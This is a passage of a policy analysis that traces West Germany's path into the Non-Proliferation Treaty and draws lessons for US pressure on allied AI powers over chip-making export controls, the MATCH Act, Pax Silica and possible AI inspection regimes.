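The eastern treaties had made the points on force and East Germany unnecessary, but Bonn did not withdraw them. It described the declaration as a summary of the understanding it had set out in 1969, so a later government could still cite the older documents. A separate note extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty to West Berlin, subject to the wartime allies' rights there.

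The only real addition was the sentence on Europe. Brandt and Schröder, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, worked it out in private talks after the CDU and CSU had proposed a new formula. Birrenbach and many of his colleagues saw the promise of this declaration as important progress. Carstens understood it to mean that the treaty could not obstruct progress towards a European union at any stage.

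Uwe Nerlich, a researcher at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik, a foreign policy institute, had advised the parties to be discreet. He thought a loud Bundestag resolution would provoke Moscow and might force allied governments to distance themselves. He recommended using the freedom the treaty left, such as looser nuclear cooperation that transferred no weapons. The parties largely followed his advice, though in November 1973 the Social Democrat Mattick had spoken openly of "our striving for a European nuclear power".

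Kuentzel concludes that the new sentence declared even the intermediate steps towards a European nuclear force compatible with the treaty. Carstens may have hoped for this, but the wording does not mention nuclear weapons, and a unilateral declaration could not change Articles I and II. The Foreign Affairs Committee was also more cautious than Carstens. According to Birrenbach's report, the committee's members agreed that the treaty allowed Britain and France to combine their nuclear forces, and allowed a European political union with central control over external security to inherit them. The government told the committee that it was not considering any nuclear cooperation beyond these two cases and NATO's existing arrangements.

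### The European option after 1990

When the two German states prepared to unite in 1990, they renounced making, possessing or controlling nuclear weapons. The treaty on unification with the four wartime Allies repeated the pledge and confirmed that the NPT would continue to apply. The pledge went well beyond the 1954 renunciation but did not settle what would happen if Germany became part of a larger European state.

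The subject came up again in 2025, when many Germans doubted that American protection would last. Shortly before he became chancellor, Friedrich Merz called for talks with France and Britain about whether their nuclear weapons could also protect Germany. Such protection does not require the European option. If France promised to defend Germany, or even stationed nuclear-armed aircraft there, the weapons and the decision to use them would remain French. NATO governments have always used the same argument to justify the American warheads in Germany.

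A German share in the decision would be different. The European Union that Bonn mentioned in its 1975 declaration has existed since 1993, but its members still run their own defence, Britain has left it, and the French president alone decides on French nuclear weapons, so it does not meet the condition the Bundestag's committee agreed on in 1974. *The German Nuclear Question, 1955-1975* argues more broadly that West Germany's accession to the NPT did not "solve" the German nuclear question. Lutsch is right on this point, because the ratification deposited in 1975 left open how much nuclear cooperation Germany could have with its European allies without forming a common state.

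## What does the case suggest for governments pressing allied AI powers?

American allies again have a technology that Washington wants to limit, artificial intelligence (AI). An allied AI power is a state under American protection that has frontier developers (companies building the most capable models), large computing capacity or control over the supply of advanced chips. AI has no treaty like the NPT, and so far Washington has mainly pressed these countries over what they sell to China. West Germany's experience is therefore a guide to problems that may come later.

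### What the allies hold

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study from the American think tank Brookings, argues that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole AI industry. But American companies depend on the allies' machines, materials and memory chips.

| Ally | What it holds | What Washington wants from it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, which makes the most advanced machines for printing chips | Tighter limits on sales to China and on repairs there |
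| Japan | Toolmakers such as Tokyo Electron, chip materials, robotics | Limits on equipment sales to China; commitment to Pax Silica |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory for AI processors; eight notable AI models in 2025, by its government's count, against 59 American and 35 Chinese | Commitment to Pax Silica |
| France | Mistral, a developer of AI models | Commitment to Pax Silica through the EU, which joined after France had at first objected |

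Britain is harder to classify because its best-known AI developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Washington can therefore press the parent company without asking the British government.

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure supplies of minerals, chips, computing power and AI models, with 24 signatories. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter saying governments could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings thinks the immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but notes that the wording could also cover a joint programme among Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

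### Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which gave the talks different names but both described an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

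On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is the American account of the conversation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over chips and export controls continued. In a speech at the same summit, Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив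 проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

The two powers therefore have no text to present to allies, whereas Washington and Moscow had one by August 1967. Another difference is that Moscow wanted West Germany to sign the NPT, so Brandt could improve relations with the Soviet Union by doing what Washington asked. Beijing does not want the Netherlands to limit its exports, so a Dutch government that complies with American demands will harm its interests in China. In this respect the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc is a closer Cold War precedent than the NPT.

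### The dispute over chip-making machines

ASML's machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and can also make advanced chips, but more slowly and with more waste.

Washington got its first concession from the Dutch in private. During Trump's first term, a Chinese customer was waiting for an EUV machine that contained too little American technology for Washington to block the sale. According to the opinion newsletter amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed and the machine never shipped. The newsletter opposes new legislation, so it has a reason to make private pressure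 look effective, but Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* confirms that the Dutch have barred EUV sales to China since 2019.

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers and then urged the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Both did so in 2023, when the Dutch extended their controls to the best DUV machines and Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment. Washington also began requiring American licences for exports of two slightly older ASML models. In September 2024 the Dutch accepted that limit in their own rules and in return took over licensing decisions on those two models from Washington.

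The ban on EUV machines has held China back, but the looser limits on DUV machines gave it time to stock up. Chinese firms accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, as they bought DUV machines in bulk. By one estimate they now have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's biggest chipmaker, uses such machines to make AI processors for Huawei. Industry insiders think only about 40 per cent of the chips made this way work, against the usual 80 per cent, and an analyst at the broker Bernstein doubts that Chinese firms can make their circuits any smaller with the tools they have. Chinese suppliers' share of the home market for chip-making tools has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter.

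Members of Congress now want to close that gap. The MATCH Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, would cover a wider range of DUV machines. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes how the Senate version would work:

- The administration would first negotiate with allies for comparable controls.
- It would have 150 days to decide whether this had succeeded, and could extend the deadline by up to 90 days.
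- If diplomacy had failed and more delay would damage American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign companies' equipment directly.
- Repairs and software updates at named Chinese plants would also need licences, which the department would normally refuse.

Dutch ministers went to Washington in June to argue against the bill for the second time in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). By mid-November the government had formally rejected it (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales this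 year, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025.

The Dutch then took the matter to the European Union. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said on 30 November that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on each other (Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*). Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The outlet belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and has an interest in publicising quarrels among American allies, but the Dutch ministers' own words support its account. Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. As of early December, Congress had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

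The United States also tried to set a deadline for Euratom, but dropped it in 1967 when the Euratom countries refused, and the inspection agreement took until 1973. Supporters of the MATCH Act could fairly answer that the six-year wait did little harm because West Germany was not building a bomb, whereas China would use a similar delay to buy machines.

Washington could not sign the NPT on West Germany's behalf, but it can now apply its export law to some foreign machines made with American technology. This makes the threat in the MATCH Act more credible than anything Johnson's officials said to Bonn, but it also gives ASML and its suppliers a reason to avoid American parts.

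### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, it changes fast, and no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments to agree on the danger. She still thinks the comparison is useful, because a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can be as instructive as one that would work.

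Others want to copy more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT, with its inspections, and the chemical weapons ban as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. It focuses on "compute", the processing power needed to train large models, which governments might control as they control uranium and plutonium. Boudreaux and his colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, are more cautious. They argue that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping others from getting the bomb. The United States and China have no comparable shared view of AI.

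*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the clearest case against applying the nuclear precedent to AI. It argues that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, and that governments can't withhold any of its inputs as they can plutonium, because smugglers move chips and anyone can copy software. It also argues that AI becomes more valuable by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

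The ban on EUV machines weakens the second argument, because a single ally has kept an essential tool from China for seven years, though the growth of Chinese toolmakers suggests that this will not last indefinitely. The third argument matters more for allies. In 1969 West Germany gave up an option it was not using. An ally that accepted limits on AI would be giving up some of its companies' growth every year, so it would probably want more in return than Bonn did.

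Hatz's review describes no study of how Washington brought its allies into the NPT. Any lessons from West Germany for pressing allied AI powers are therefore inferences from a single case, not published findings.

### Which parts of the settlement would carry over?

If Washington and Beijing agree on limits to AI, allies will want to see the text while they can still change it. In 1966 Rusk showed the new wording of Article I to the Soviets first, and Bonn's complaints about consultation lasted into the following year. Washington would lose little by sharing a draft early. But allies might have less influence over an AI agreement than Bonn had over the NPT. Moscow would not ratify the NPT without West Germany's signature, whereas Beijing has not made its own restraint depend on the Netherlands or Japan.

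Consultation could only partly replace ownership. In the Nuclear Planning Group, Bonn got information about weapons the American government owned and a say in planning their use. Private companies hold the leading AI models, so American officials can't promise an ally much insight into them unless the companies cooperate. Washington could still share test results and incident warnings, and an ally could reasonably ask for at least what Bessent expects to exchange with China.

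Allies would also notice who gains from such an arrangement. SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* observes that non-proliferation helps nuclear powers keep political influence over their non-nuclear allies. The clause on "duplicative initiatives" in the draft letter on Pax Silica therefore looks like a mistake. Washington gave up little by leaving the European option open for Bonn, because no European federation was in sight. A joint European, Japanese and South Korean programme would be more realistic than that federation was, so leaving room for it would mean accepting some competition.

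Allies may most want a guarantee of civil use. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. Bonn had feared a similar cut-off of enriched uranium in 1967. A written promise of access to chips and models, with notice before any suspension, would address the same fear about AI. It would not prevent every dispute, since Washington objected to Bonn's Brazilian contract despite Article IV.

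A promise about civil use is also harder to define for AI than for nuclear technology. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use, because a country can run reactors without bomb-grade enrichment or reprocessing. The line was less clear in practice, since West German firms wanted reprocessing for civil breeder reactors. But civil and military uses overlap more in AI, because the same model can do office work and help plan a military operation. Chip-making tools have the same problem. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

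An EU body might take on part of Euratom's role, and the nearest candidate is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Letting it carry out inspections would help in Europe, as Euratom's inspectors did, because companies would deal with an authority they already knew. The Dutch takeover of ASML's licensing in 2024 also suggests that allies accept limits more readily when they apply the rules themselves.

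The comparison fails in other ways:

- Euratom owned the material it inspected, but the AI Office owns no chips or models.
- The Commission is also promoting European AI, with a tender for up to seven large computing centres backed by as much as €10 billion of public money. China could object to "self-inspection" as the Soviets did.
- Britain, Japan and South Korea are outside the EU. Japan refused stricter treatment than Euratom's members received, and would probably do so again.

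Any inspectorate would also need something to count. The Karlsruhe method worked because inspectors could weigh plutonium going in and coming out. Hatz reports that some researchers want to track advanced chips, since chips are physical objects from a few suppliers. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and someone can take a trained model out of a building as a file. Lithography machines may be easier to follow because they are few and need the maker's engineers. Even so, outsiders can only estimate how many DUV machines China has.

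Audits of AI companies would raise a stronger fear of espionage than nuclear inspections did. An inspector at a West German plant might have learned how a process worked, but someone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would have the model itself. The 1971 solution of confining inspectors to a few agreed points still seems useful. Inspectors might check the number of processors and the electricity use at a computing centre without reading any code. This would show how much computing a company could do, but not what it was doing, so it could not replace tests of the models. It would also be unwise to rely on instruments alone, since Häfele's were not enough by themselves.

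Governments that wait for perfect inspections may wait a long time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty, would leave many of the details to later agreements, as the NPT did. Leaving details open let Brandt sign the NPT in 1969, but IAEA inspectors did not reach West Germany until 1977. AI would change too much in eight years for this arrangement to work without interim checks, such as tests by the ally's own government.

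A limited term would probably be easier to offer for AI than it was for the NPT in 1968. Export controls buy time, as *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues, and nobody knows how much. Short terms are already common between Washington and Beijing, whose trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. An ally could accept a limit of two or three years more easily than an open-ended one, but it would still want an individual right to leave at the end, which Bonn did not get in the NPT.

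No promise about AI would reassure an ally as much as American divisions reassured Bonn. Troops take months to withdraw, and everyone can see them go, whereas a directive ended access to the two Anthropic models in June 2026. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea still rely on American military protection, and Brookings expects that Washington could use security relationships to discourage them from acting independently. Washington can therefore apply a good deal of diffuse pressure. If it made the link explicit, it would put a much larger alliance at risk over machines or models.

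A change of government could settle a dispute over AI, as it determined when West Germany signed the treaty, but outsiders can't arrange one. Nixon's restraint before the 1969 election at least gave the treaty's opponents no new American threat to use. The Dutch case is different because American demands have grown. Rutte's governments agreed to the export controls of 2019 and 2023, while Jetten's opposes a bill that goes well beyond them. The pressure also comes from both parties in Congress, so waiting for a new president might not help The Hague.
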